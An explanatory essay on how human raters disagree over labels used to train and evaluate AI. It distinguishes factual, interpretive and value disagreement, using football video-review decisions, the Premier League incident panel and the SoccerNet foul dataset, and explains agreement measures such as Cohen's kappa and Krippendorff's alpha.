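# Factual and interpretive disagreement in human judgments used to train AI

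## What raters can disagree about and how agreement is measured

AI developers depend on people to label data. One person marks a comment as toxic, or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a second person often disagrees about the same item. One of them may have missed something, they may have seen the same thing but applied the rule differently, or their answers may reflect the side each was already on. These causes of disagreement call for different responses. A *rater* is any person or AI model whose judgment of an item is recorded as a label, such as an annotator, a referee, a doctor or an ordinary user. A *verdict* is a judgment that the item did or did not meet a rule or standard, such as "foul", "unsafe" or "better answer".

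### One touch of the ball, three disputes

Germany played Denmark in Dortmund on 29 June 2024, in the round of sixteen of football's European Championship. A cross from the German defender David Raum brushed the arm of the Danish defender Joachim Andersen inside the penalty area. The video assistant referee (VAR), who watches replays and can recommend that the referee look again, intervened. The referee, Michael Oliver, checked the footage and gave Germany a penalty (Associated Press, *Denmark rulings show how video review at Euro 2024 moved on*, 2024). Kai Havertz scored it, and Germany won 2–0.

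People could disagree about whether the ball touched Andersen at all. This is *factual disagreement*, in which raters differ about what happened or what is present in the item. More evidence can settle it, at least in principle. The match ball contained a sensor, and Sky Sports carried a statement that the sensor had accurately recorded the touch of Andersen's hand, so anyone who thought the ball had missed was mistaken. Sometimes the evidence has to be better than eyesight. According to AsiaOne's *What to know about new rules and technology* (2026), sensors in a similar ball detected a Croatian touch in the build-up to Croatia's late equaliser against Portugal at the 2026 World Cup. Even video replays could not show the touch, which made the goal offside.

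But contact alone does not make a handball. Under the current rule, in the English Football Association's *Law 12 Fouls and Misconduct* (2026), a touch is an offence if the player handles the ball deliberately, or if the arm has made the body "unnaturally bigger", meaning that the player's movement neither explains nor justifies the arm's position. (Scoring with the arm is an offence even by accident.) Sports Mole's *Denmark blast controversial penalty, offside decisions in Euro 2024 Germany defeat* (2024) judged Andersen's arm unnatural. FourFourTwo's *Euro 2024* (2024) called it handball under practically any version of the rules, but acknowledged many messages from people who disagreed. Disagreement is *interpretive* when raters agree on what is present but differ on what the rule means or where its threshold lies.

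Experts still disagree about interpretation. *Time to try again on handball?* (Davison, 2026) describes a late penalty for Celtic against Motherwell in the Scottish league. The head of Scottish refereeing defended the penalty, but an independent panel ruled by two to one that the video assistant referee (VAR) should not have recommended a review. Organisations also differ. Referees in England's Premier League set a fairly high bar for handball, and the Premier League's *Handball* (2024) guidance gives a clear deflection more weight than the position of the arm. UEFA, which runs the European competitions, seemed to Davison to want a penalty whenever an arm blocks a shot or a cross, unless the defender holds it tight to the body. In the 2026 Champions League semi-finals, Arsenal and Bayern Munich both conceded penalties after the ball had come off a defender's own body onto the arm, and people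 could find those decisions harsh without disputing the path of the ball.

Denmark's coach, Kasper Hjulmand, criticised the rule itself. The New Straits Times quoted him complaining about "the ridiculous handball rules" and about a Danish goal that the VAR had disallowed for offside a minute earlier. Hjulmand held up a photograph on his phone and said that the margin was one centimetre. He objected to deciding a goal on that measurement, not to the measurement itself. This is *value disagreement*, in which people differ on what the rule or standard ought to be. Neither sensor data nor a closer reading of Law 12 can settle it. People who agree that the handball rule needs changing may still want different rules. The former assistant referee Darren Cann suggested punishing only deliberate handball, as the laws did before 2019. Davison would have referees weigh how avoidable the touch was against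 how much advantage it brought, so that an unavoidable touch that stops a near-certain goal would still be an offence.

A *partisan label* is one that an outsider could predict better from the item and the rater's side in a dispute than from the item alone. Partisanship is a pattern in who gives which answer, and loyalty can produce it in disputes about facts, meaning or values. Suppose a football player is accused of handball. One supporter of his team watches a blurred replay and doesn't see the ball touch his arm. Another sees the touch but judges the arm's position natural, and a third accepts that it was handball but calls the rule absurd.

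One coach's complaint is weak evidence of partisanship. AsiaOne reported that the coaches of Switzerland, Croatia and Egypt all complained at the 2026 World Cup after decisions went against them. Some of this was probably partisanship, but a losing coach also has the best reason to notice a bad rule, and reporters are more likely to ask. Showing that labels are partisan requires raters from both sides to judge the same items, or the same rater to judge matched incidents with the teams swapped. Even a partisan label may be correct, since one side of a dispute can be right.

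The same ambiguity appears in labels for AI. Xu and Jurgens (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement, that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with what they label toxic, including how they judge African American English. They argue that disagreement in such settings often reflects social perspective rather than noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, list ideological bias among the causes of annotator error. The correlation alone does not show whether a difference in labels reflects perspective or error. Xu and Jurgens also found that demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences on less charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

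### Where the lines blur

Real disputes are less tidy than the definitions above. In the best-known example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, and that around this core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Two park keepers can agree on every physical fact about a toy car and still disagree about whether it is a vehicle. Because the facts do not come "neatly labeled", as Hart put it, someone has to take responsibility for choosing the label.

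So far the example is ordinary interpretive disagreement, but Hart's next point complicates the definitions by suggesting that interpretive disagreement at the edge of a rule can also be disagreement about values. Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because it yields conclusions only once someone has classified the thing in question. Hart granted that what makes one decision there better than another seems to be some idea of what the law *ought* to be. A keeper who thinks the park is for quiet may count an electric toy car as a vehicle, while a keeper who thinks it is for children may not. They appear to be arguing about a word, but they disagree about what the rule should achieve.

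In a reply the same year, Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from clear that the rule should keep the memorial out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as attacking the idea that words alone could fix even the core, because one always has to know what the rule is for.

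Hart's picture is more useful for labelling than Fuller's, even if Fuller is right that no verdict is wholly free of questions about purpose. According to Schauer, Hart thought the sceptics of his day had focused on difficult appeal cases and underestimated how easily rules settle everyday ones. Anyone who studies disputed labels risks the same mistake, because disputed items come disproportionately from the penumbra and provide little evidence of how often raters apply the rule without difficulty.

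The border between fact and interpretation is also blurred, because a descriptive question can contain a threshold that raters have to set themselves. Suppose a form asks whether a tackle involved "high contact". The rater has to decide how far up the leg a boot must land to be high, and two raters who see the contact identically can draw that line in different places. Law 12 has many terms like this. Measuring the force of a tackle would not settle whether it was "excessive", because the definition depends on how much force was *necessary* and on whether the player endangered an opponent's safety.

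Drafters can spare raters from having to judge a threshold themselves by defining it in writing. Even the word "arm" needed a definition in the handball rule, which says the arm ends level with the bottom of the armpit. With that definition, raters who disagree about whether the ball hit the arm or the shoulder are mostly disagreeing about where it landed. How factual a question is therefore depends on its wording. A rough check is to ask whether two people who saw exactly the same thing could still give different answers.

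### From labels to AI systems

Human labels are used at several points in AI development. Developers train classifiers, models that sort items into categories such as toxic and harmless, on items that people have already sorted. They also train *reward models*, which score answers. Raters choose between two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to predict their preferences (commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns choices between pairs into scores). Developers then use its scores to train another model, typically a chatbot, to give answers that score well. Human labels also serve as the reference answers in evaluation sets, which developers use to test finished systems. Often several people label each item and the developers keep the majority's answer. Xu and Jurgens object that the majority can outvote the real experts, and that keeping only its answer hides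 that some items have more than one valid reading. The harm from a bad label depends on how it is used. In a training set, a wrong label can lead a model to learn something false, and in an evaluation set it counts against a model that answered correctly. If a reward model learns from a contested reading that won by one vote, the chatbot trained on its scores can learn to favour that reading.

Chew and colleagues borrow a way of thinking about such labels from survey research, where statisticians have long treated an answer as an imperfect measurement. In their basic model a label is a sum:

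label = true value + difficulty of the item + tendency of the rater + slip of the moment

The difficulty term covers items that mislead even careful people. Xu and Jurgens give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. The rater term covers stable habits, such as a person without medical knowledge getting the same health claim wrong every time. The last term covers tiredness and distraction, and it is not small. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

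This sum sorts disagreement by its source, which is different from sorting it into facts, interpretation and values. A rater who misperceives, one who reads the rule strictly and one who favours a team could all show the same stable tendency. The sum also assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues offer a second version, for matters such as hate speech, in which the true label may differ between raters. To find out whether raters disagree about facts, interpretation or values, researchers have to ask them more than one question about the same item and measure agreement on each.

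### Kappa, and what one number can hide

The percentage of items on which two raters agree flatters them, because two people who guess will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes the guessing out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which the raters would match if each kept the same overall proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower than chance.

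Now take two raters who watch the same 100 clips of tackles and answer two questions about each: was there contact, and was it a foul? Each answers yes about half the time to both. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for the matching yeses plus 0.5 × 0.5 for the matching noes, which comes to 0.5. They agree about contact in 95 clips, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90. They agree about the foul in 65 clips, and kappa is (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. These counts would produce those figures:

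| Question | Both yes | Only rater A yes | Only rater B yes | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there contact? | 48 | 2 | 3 | 47 | 0.90 |
| Was it a foul? | 33 | 17 | 18 | 32 | 0.30 |

From the foul answers alone, we couldn't tell whether a kappa of 0.30 came from unclear footage or from different ideas of what a foul is. Better cameras would help only with unclear footage. The contact answers show that the raters mostly disagreed about what a foul is. They differed about contact in only 5 clips, so they gave the same answer about contact in at least 30 of the 35 clips where they disagreed about a foul.

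Raters who agree on that one fact may still have differed about how fast the defender was moving or who reached the ball first, and Law 12 punishes some attempted kicks and trips that never connect. A good form would ask about every feature the rule makes relevant. The gap between the two kappas also cannot separate disagreement about interpretation from disagreement about values, since a rater who finds the foul rule too soft may apply a harsher one without saying so.

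Kappa is 0.30 whether or not partisanship caused the disagreement, so detecting partisanship requires looking at the clips on which the raters disagreed. Suppose rater A supports the red team and rater B the blue. If nearly all of the 17 clips in which only A saw a foul show a red player on the ground, and nearly all of the 18 in which only B saw one show a blue player, loyalty is the likely explanation. If red and blue players appear evenly in both groups, there is no such reason to suspect it.

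Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who have each labelled every item. In large labelling projects, dozens of people usually each label a share of the items, and some labels are missing because people skip items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled together. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. Football's Law 12, for example, grades challenges as careless (no card), reckless (yellow card) or using excessive force (red card). Basic kappa treats all mismatches between these grades as equal. If the grades are numbered 1 to 3 and alpha uses squared distances, confusing careless with reckless counts as 1 and confusing careless with excessive force counts as 4.

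Kappa and alpha also depend on how common each answer is. Suppose the two raters still agree about contact in 95 clips, but contact is rare, so that both say yes in 3 clips, both say no in 92, and they disagree on the same 5. Chance agreement rises to 0.896 and kappa drops from 0.90 to 0.52. If all 95 agreements are noes, kappa is −0.02. The kappa of 0.52 is still informative, because at least one rater reported contact in 8 clips and both reported it in only 3, so they are not good at finding the same cases. But it is not comparable with a kappa from a set where yes and no are equally common. The contact and foul figures in the table are comparable because both questions split the clips about evenly. Unsafe chatbot answers may be rare in one test set and common in another, which is a good reason to publish the full counts next to any kappa.

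High agreement does not show that raters are correct. If a hundred people looked for the touch in the build-up to Croatia's disallowed goal on replays, where AsiaOne reports it was invisible, they would presumably agree that there was none, and they would be wrong. Raters can also agree on a wrong interpretation. *Laws of the Game 2021/22* (2021), a presentation of that season's changes to football's rules, says that people had come to view some high-profile handball decisions as correct even though those decisions had misapplied the law. It also says that some inconsistency will remain whatever the wording, because judging handball is subjective, so low agreement does not prove that anyone has been careless.

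Hart describes a judge who settles on fixed criteria for a vehicle: it normally runs on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself. Two judges using that list would agree almost perfectly, but they would ban the electric toy car and allow the bicycle regardless of the rule's purpose. Partisan raters can agree just as closely if they are all on the same side. A panel of Danish supporters might be close to unanimous about Andersen's arm, and so might a panel of German supporters. The disagreement would appear only when someone compared the two panels.

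## Video review in professional football

Football's video review system has to separate factual from interpretive disagreement during a match, because officials handle the two differently. It also leaves an unusually useful record, because in England's Premier League the same five-person panel votes on whether the referee made the right call in a clip and then, separately, on whether the video assistant referee (VAR) should have intervened.

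### How officials sort decisions

Officials follow the *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* of the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes football's laws. The referee must first make a decision as if there were no video, and may not put off a difficult one until the replay. The VAR then checks the footage of every goal, penalty incident and possible red card. If nothing looks badly wrong, the VAR usually stays silent. If the referee has probably made a "clear and obvious error" or missed something serious, the VAR tells the referee, who decides whether to hold a review and always makes the final decision.

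For factual matters, such as where a player stood, where the ball struck a body or whether it went out of play, the VAR usually tells the referee what the footage shows. For what IFAB calls subjective decisions, such as how intense a challenge was, the referee watches the replay on a monitor beside the pitch. Officials should generally use slow motion only for facts and judge intensity at normal speed, since slowing a challenge down can make it look worse. For handball, they need slow motion to check whether the ball hit the arm and normal speed to decide whether that was an offence.

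The same physical event can fall into either group, depending on how the rule is worded. The Premier League (2025) gives two examples from the 2024–25 season. A shot by Arsenal's Mikel Merino went in off the arm of a teammate, Kai Havertz. A player cannot score with his arm, even by accident, so the VAR only had to confirm the contact, and the referee disallowed the goal without going to the monitor. In another match, the ball bounced off the arm of Nottingham Forest's Ibrahim Sangaré before a teammate scored. The contact was just as clear, but because Sangaré was not the scorer, the officials had to decide whether he had handled the ball deliberately. They thought he had put his arms out to break a fall, so they allowed the goal.

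Factual decisions involve some choices too. Since 2021–22 the league has judged offside with thicker lines, which give attackers the benefit of the doubt, and the thickness is a choice. Early in the 2026–27 season the panel recorded a disallowed Liverpool goal as a "factual offside", although the ruling depended on a judgement that a defender who touched the pass had not played it in a controlled way. The footage is also sometimes inconclusive. No replay showed whether the ball had gone out of play before a Newcastle goal against Arsenal in 2023–24, so the referee's decision to award the goal stood.

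Under the "clear and obvious" test, the referee's verdict therefore stands both when the evidence is missing and when people could reasonably disagree. The Premier League's *Competition Guidance Handbook* (2026) tells officials that VAR is not there "to re-referee incidents", and it lists ending debates about subjective calls among the things VAR cannot do.

### Five panellists and two questions

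The Premier League created its Key Match Incidents panel in 2022–23. Three of the five members are former players or coaches. The league and Pro Ref, the refereeing organisation, each supply one of the other two. According to the Premier League, the members receive clips before each meeting, watch them again together, discuss them and then vote.

Until August 2026 the league kept the full judgments private, as the Deccan Chronicle's *Premier League To Share Independent Body's Review of Referee, VAR Decisions* reported. BBC Sport nevertheless saw those for 2025–26 and published a list of 25 VAR errors, up from 18 the season before. In three cases the VAR intervened wrongly, and in two the referee wrongly rejected the VAR's advice. The other 20 were missed interventions, in which the panel thought that the referee had made a mistake and that the VAR should have acted on it. The votes on those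 20 went as follows:

| Size of the majority | Was the referee wrong? | Should the VAR have stepped in? |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 11 incidents | 5 incidents |
| 4–1 | 6 incidents | 7 incidents |
| 3–2 | 3 incidents | 8 incidents |

The members had the same footage for both votes. When Newcastle's Dan Burn stood on the foot of Brentford's Dango Ouattara, all five thought the referee should have given a penalty, but two thought the VAR was right not to intervene. Since all five agreed there was a foul, they disagreed about how bad a mistake has to be before it counts as "clear and obvious".

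Some of the extra division may come from doubt about the facts rather than from interpretation. A mistake can be unclear because it was small or because nobody can be sure it happened. The panel voted 4–1 that the VAR was right not to intervene over a possible handball by Manchester United's Benjamin Sesko. According to BBC's *Three more VAR errors confirmed by Premier League panel*, the majority saw no conclusive evidence that he had handled the ball. The panel's two questions cannot separate doubt about the facts from a strict reading of the threshold. A third question about whether the contact happened would help.

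The 20 incidents are also a selected group, because each was included only if a majority of the panel faulted both the referee and the VAR. This excludes every incident in which the panel supported the officials, as well as another 29 mistakes, counted by BBC Sport, that the panel thought fell below the threshold for VAR. In one of those 29, from West Ham's match at Brentford, the panel voted 3–2 that West Ham should have had a penalty and 4–1 that the VAR was right not to recommend a review.

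The league now publishes all the verdicts, which removes this problem. They cover 29 incidents from the first round of the 2026–27 Premier League and 27 from the second. The panel was unanimous on the first question in 50 of the 56. The six split votes all concerned fouls or handball, and none concerned offside or whether a foul had happened inside the penalty area. The members also agreed about most fouls and handballs, as Hart would have expected of everyday cases.

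The choice of incidents greatly affects measured agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the first vote is about 0.83 across the 56 incidents, but only 0.02 across the 20 missed interventions. Like kappa, alpha falls when nearly all the answers are the same, and the majority said "wrong" for every one of the missed interventions.

The table shows more disagreement on the second question, but the newer votes show that this depends on the incidents. In September 2026 the panel voted 3–2 that Liverpool's goalkeeper, Alisson, had not committed the foul for which Nottingham Forest won a penalty, then 5–0 that the VAR was right to leave the penalty in place. Raters divide over items near the threshold they have to apply. Alisson's challenge was near the threshold for a foul but well short of the threshold for a clear error, whereas many of the 20 incidents from 2025–26 were obvious fouls that only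 just counted as clear errors.

The members talk before they vote, and one persuasive former player can sway the other four, so 50 unanimous votes are not 250 independent judgements.

Clearer written rules may reduce the division, but they have not ended it. Five of the 20 missed interventions were penalties for holding. The 2026–27 handbook defines punishable holding as holding that affects the opponent's ability to play or challenge for the ball, or that has nothing to do with playing football. As Babalola (2026) reported in *EPL*, the panel still found in November 2026 that Liverpool should have had a penalty when an Arsenal player pulled back Alexander Isak.

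### What an accuracy figure measures

The best-known evidence that video review works comes from *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz and colleagues, 2021), which covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, which led to 795 reviews. Half of the checks took 22 seconds or less. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% before VAR involvement to 98.3% after it, so the error rate fell by nearly four-fifths.

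To determine which decisions were correct, Spitz and colleagues relied on between five and ten referees and left out the "grey zone" decisions on which those referees did not all agree, according to Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026) in *Psychology at the screen*. This was a sensible way to get a reliable set of correct answers, but it means that the 98.3% figure covers only decisions on which experts could agree. The study is good evidence that video catches oversights, but it provides very little evidence about the calls that people keep arguing over.

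The Premier League includes disputed calls in its accuracy figures and judges them by the panel's majority view. During the 2023–24 season, its chief football officer, Tony Scholes, said in the league's *VAR getting us more right decisions but fan experience can improve* that accuracy was 82% before VAR and 96% with it. Of the 57 correct interventions Scholes counted, 24 fixed factual mistakes, and the other 33 were counted as correct because most of the panel agreed with them.

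The Premier League reports that over the first 56 incidents of 2026–27, officials were right 84% of the time on the field and 96% of the time after VAR, but the two percentages use different standards. The panel judged nine of the 56 original calls wrong, which gives the 84%. VARs corrected four of those nine, which leaves 51 of 56 right, or 91%. The league can reach 96% only by also counting as correct three penalty decisions that the panel thought wrong, but not clearly wrong. There is a case for doing so when grading the VARs, whose job is only to fix clear errors, but the gap between the two percentages then exaggerates how many mistakes VARs removed.

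The season totals also depend on a few close votes. Eight of the 20 missed interventions in 2025–26 depended on a single vote. If one member had voted the other way in each, the season's total would have been 17 errors instead of 25, a slight fall from the previous season's 18 rather than a rise. Other close votes could have added errors, and the previous season's total must have been just as sensitive to single votes, so these totals are not good evidence that VARs got worse.

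None of the 25 errors concerned an offside line, the location of a foul or whether the ball was out of play. VARs do make factual mistakes (Scholes acknowledged one that denied Liverpool a goal at Tottenham), but cameras and measurements can reveal them without a vote. No comparable check exists for the force of a tackle. The league says that the panel provides a view of what the game expects from its officials. If so, an accurate referee is one who applies the panel's standard. A league can reasonably want this kind of accuracy, but it is different from accuracy about where the ball was.

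### Why referees change their minds at the monitor

Walker and colleagues studied how often referees change their decision when a video assistant referee (VAR) disagrees and sends them to the monitor. They found 250 monitor reviews in match reports from 1,520 Premier League games between 2021–22 and 2024–25. In five, the referee had not seen the incident live and so had no decision to overturn. In the other 245, referees overturned their own decision 233 times (95%).

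Perhaps VARs are good at picking out mistakes. Walker favours this explanation in the University of Bradford's *Football's VAR likely subject to 'proximity bias' says Bradford psychologist*, saying that a high rate is to be expected because referees visit the monitor to review a potential error. VARs are selective. If they checked incidents as often as in the matches that Spitz and colleagues studied, fewer than 4% of checks sent the referee to the monitor.

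Or perhaps referees defer to the video assistant referee (VAR). They don't judge the clip afresh, because by the time they reach the screen, the VAR, who has more camera angles, has told them that they have probably made a clear error. The VAR has also chosen the first angle and replay speed, although the referee can ask for others.

The 95% figure doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If the advice is nearly always good, a fully independent referee will behave almost identically to one with no independence. The panel's assessment is that the advice is nearly always good. BBC Sport records 105 overturned decisions in 2025–26, only three of them wrongly overturned.

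Cases of bad advice better show whether referees use their own judgement. According to BBC Sport's figures, VARs intervened wrongly 24 times over the four seasons from 2022–23. Referees rejected a VAR's advice 12 times, and the panel faulted three of those refusals, so they apparently resisted bad advice about nine times and followed it up to 24 times. The comparison is rough, since some of the 24 may not have involved the monitor, but it suggests that referees exercise some judgement and that a mistaken VAR still usually gets the decision changed. A referee who follows bad advice may honestly agree with it, however. One of the three wrong interventions in 2025–26 deprived Sunderland of a goal, and the panel itself split 3–2 over whether the VAR was wrong.

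Evidence from the Netherlands is just as hard to interpret. Walker and colleagues cite work by Garretsen and colleagues on the top Dutch league, where younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions and referees rejected their advice more often. Referees may have been influenced by the VAR's rank as well as the footage. But junior VARs who recommend more reviews probably also recommend more doubtful ones, which referees should reject more often.

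In its press release, the university highlighted a third possibility, that nearby home supporters influence the referee. Nine of the 12 decisions that referees upheld concerned the home team, but so did 148 of the 245 they reviewed. Referees therefore upheld about 6% of home-team decisions and 3% of away-team ones. Twelve cases are far too few to establish a bias, and Walker and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of home advantage, the score, the time, the season or the size of the crowd. The university also said that the nine decisions *favoured* the home team, but the study recorded only which team each decision was about.

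The 95% is probably due mostly to good selection and partly to deference. A training exercise could measure the deference by having referees review a mixture of sound and mistaken decisions and telling only half of the referees that a colleague had recommended a change. AI developers could run the same experiment on adjudication, in which a senior rater re-examines a disputed label, often knowing what a colleague thought of it.

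### Where an incident begins

People can watch the same footage, agree about every contact in it and still disagree about which parts belong to the incident. The timing of a contact is sometimes a factual question that anyone with the footage can check. Manchester City's Bernardo Silva held back Everton's Merlin Röhl at a corner in May 2026. The VAR thought the holding came before the kick, when the ball was not in play and the referee could not give a penalty. The panel voted 5–0 that Silva was still holding Röhl after the kick.

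No such check was available for two decisions at the 2026 World Cup. Egypt led Argentina 1–0 in the round of 16 when Mostafa Ziko appeared to score a second. The VAR recommended a review because Egypt's Marwan Attia had earlier stepped on Lisandro Martínez's foot, more than 80 metres from the goal. The referee disallowed the goal, and Argentina won 3–2. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou of Western University report that two former referees disagreed about whether the foul and the goal were connected. Chris Foy thought it was all one move, because the ball kept travelling forward. Mark Clattenburg thought that the time and distance had broken the connection. Timing the footage could establish how long the gap was, which Schneider and Zhou's article gives as both 17 seconds and nearly a minute, but not whether it was too long. FIFA, which runs the World Cup, says that an attacking phase has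 no fixed limit of time or distance.

In the quarter-final between Norway and England, Torbjørn Heggem appeared to put Norway ahead after a corner. Replays showed that Erling Haaland had pushed England's Elliot Anderson to the ground before the ball was in play. A clarification for the tournament allowed officials to review an attacker's offence before a restart if it directly affected a goal. They cancelled the goal and had the corner retaken, and Norway lost 2–1 after extra time. But Haaland and Anderson had been jostling before the push, and the review did not appear to cover Anderson's part. A clip that started a few seconds earlier would still have shown the push, but it might have changed how people judged it.

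Schneider and Zhou propose that a review should reach back only to the point where possession, positions and the chance to challenge for the ball had genuinely reset. They also want FIFA to publish the timing and distance involved after important reviews. The Premier League's guidance, published the month after the tournament, is similar. It classes the attacking phase as subjective, sets no limit on time or passes, and tells officials to consider the attack's momentum and whether the defence could reset. The league has also adopted a version of the World Cup clarification, for corners and free kicks. Under either approach, somebody still has to decide when play has reset. Publishing the reasoning would at least show that Foy and Clattenburg disagreed about when play had reset, not about the foul.

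Even a decision that looks purely factual can depend on this choice. In a match against Newcastle in 2024–25, Bournemouth scored after the ball had briefly gone out of play. The VAR had clear evidence that it was out and recommended disallowing the goal. But according to the Premier League, the goal would have stood if the VAR had judged that a new phase of play began after the ball went out and before Bournemouth scored. A panel watching a ready-made clip may never notice such a disagreement, because whoever cut the clip has already decided where the incident starts. The same is true of a rater who sees only the last exchange of a long conversation with a chatbot.

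## Referees judging the same clips, and models trained on their calls

*Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2024) measured how often referees agree when each judges alone, rather than on a panel like the Premier League's. The participants were 15 certified referees, each of whom had officiated in at least 200 official matches, and 15 football players. They were shown 77 incidents from three camera angles side by side, with no limit on time or replays, and could watch in slow motion or frame by frame. They then named the type of foul, chose one of four verdicts (no offence, offence without a card, yellow card or red card) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

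### How far the referees agreed

The average kappa between two referees' verdicts was 0.213, about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Players agreed about as much, at 0.223. The seven referees who worked in the top division of their country were unanimous on 16% of the incidents and gave three different verdicts on 28%. The eight less senior referees were unanimous on only 2%.

The unanimity figures make agreement look worse than it is, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. If each top-level referee had independently chosen the most popular verdict 77% of the time, all seven would have matched on about 16% of incidents (0.77⁷ ≈ 0.16). For the eight others, the corresponding figure is about 61%. The kappa also doesn't account for how far apart two verdicts are, and no incident drew all four verdicts from either group. Even so, the results make the Premier League panel's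 frequent unanimity less impressive, since its five members only had to answer yes or no.

One tackle split the referees three ways. The defender played the ball, and some referees thought this ruled out a free kick. Others thought he had still disregarded the danger to his opponent and gave him a yellow card. They disagreed about whether playing the ball excuses the rest of the tackle. Neither side's argument depended on denying that he had played the ball, so another camera angle would not have helped. Law 12's grading of challenges seems to favour the referees who chose yellow, but the others could reply that a player who reaches the ball has usually taken care.

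The referees were still fairly confident in their verdicts, with an average rating of 3.67 against 3.33 for the players, a statistically significant difference. But the players agreed with each other just as well, so the referees' higher confidence did not reflect greater consistency. Held and colleagues compared group averages, so an individual referee may still be more confident about incidents that other referees would judge the same way. A developer should check this before giving confident labels more weight.

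Referees can agree much better than this if they have learned a common interpretation. Bauch, Leyhr and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty kick or not?*, asked 154 referees, assistants and instructors from Germany's top three divisions whether each of 30 handball incidents was punishable. They too could replay the clips freely. Their answers matched those of UEFA's referees committee 84% of the time. UEFA considered half of the incidents punishable, so chance agreement is 0.5 however strict a referee is, and the average kappa with UEFA is 0.68. This measures agreement with a committee, on a different offence, so it is not directly comparable with 0.213. But UEFA gives referees detailed, unpublished guidelines on handball, which probably account for some of the gap.

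Coaches and players judged 18 of the same clips and matched UEFA on only 64% and 68% of them, even though they could display the text of the handball law above each video. Referees mostly considered whether the arm's position was natural, while coaches and players gave more weight to whether the player could have avoided the touch and how much it affected play. Davison wanted a new handball law to weigh similar factors. Some coaches and players may therefore have been applying the rule they would prefer, in which case a disagreement about values looked like one about interpretation.

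### One referee as the answer key

The 77 incidents came from SoccerNet-MVFouls, a dataset for training and testing AI models. Held, Cioppa and colleagues had released it a year earlier in *VARS* (2023). The dataset contains 3,901 incidents from 500 matches in the main European leagues, each with the live footage and at least one replay. One professional referee with six years' experience labelled all of them. This referee could watch every available angle at any speed and did not see the match referee's decision.

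The form had separate questions about ten properties. Several were close to factual: whether the players made contact, whether it involved the upper or lower body, whether the player played the ball or at least tried to, and whether the ball touched anyone's arm. Others were verdicts, such as whether there was an offence and how severe it was. The referee could also answer "Between" when foul and no foul seemed equally valid, or mark a severity as borderline between two levels. About 17% of the severity labels were borderline.

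Held and colleagues left these grey cases out of the severity task they set for AI models. The human study used the same four verdicts and drew its 77 incidents from the test set, so the original referee had presumably considered all 77 clear. The 15 referees who later judged them, with unlimited replays, could not agree on most of them. A label such as "borderline" is useful, but one person cannot reliably tell which incidents others will dispute.

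A model's accuracy on this dataset is the share of incidents on which it gives the same answer as that one referee. The 15 referees in the human study matched those answers on just under 60% of verdicts, and the players on 58%. A model that copied the original referee perfectly would score 100% and still disagree with the average referee in the study about four times in ten. On the more descriptive question of what type of foul they had seen, referees matched 70% of the dataset's labels and players 75%, even though that question had eight possible answers instead of four.

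The same caution applies when the dataset is used to grade match referees. The match referee had given a foul in every incident in the dataset. The labelling referee saw no offence in 368 of them, and Held and colleagues counted these as errors by the match referees. On that count, the error rate for the type of foul called a "challenge" is 25%. The labelling referee had replays and the match referees did not, so many of the 368 probably were errors, but others may have been ordinary differences of interpretation.

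The AI model in the 2024 study matched the labels on 51% of the 77 verdicts, using one-second clips where the humans had five seconds. More recent scores come from an annual competition run by SoccerNet, the research group behind the dataset. *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (Giancola, Cioppa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best foul-recognition model scored 52.2%, up from 44.8% for the previous year's winner. These figures are *balanced accuracies*, meaning that the organisers calculate the share of correct answers within each category and average those shares, so that the few red cards count as much as the many fouls without a card. They then average the scores for type of foul and severity.

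The choice of measure changes which model looks better. On severity, the 2025 winner matched the labels on 39% of incidents, while the organisers' baseline model matched 48%. But the winner had a higher balanced accuracy, 56% compared with 34%, because it was better at recognising the rarer verdicts.

The 2026 competition included fouls as one of 14 categories in a multiple-choice test about football, alongside categories such as shirt numbers and camera angles, rather than as a separate contest (Cioppa, Giancola and colleagues, 2026, *SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results*). The best entry answered 98% of the 500 questions correctly. The ranking uses one score for all 14 categories, so it does not show how well the entries judged the severity of fouls. The winning team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and, for ambiguous questions, had it observe and judge in separate rounds.

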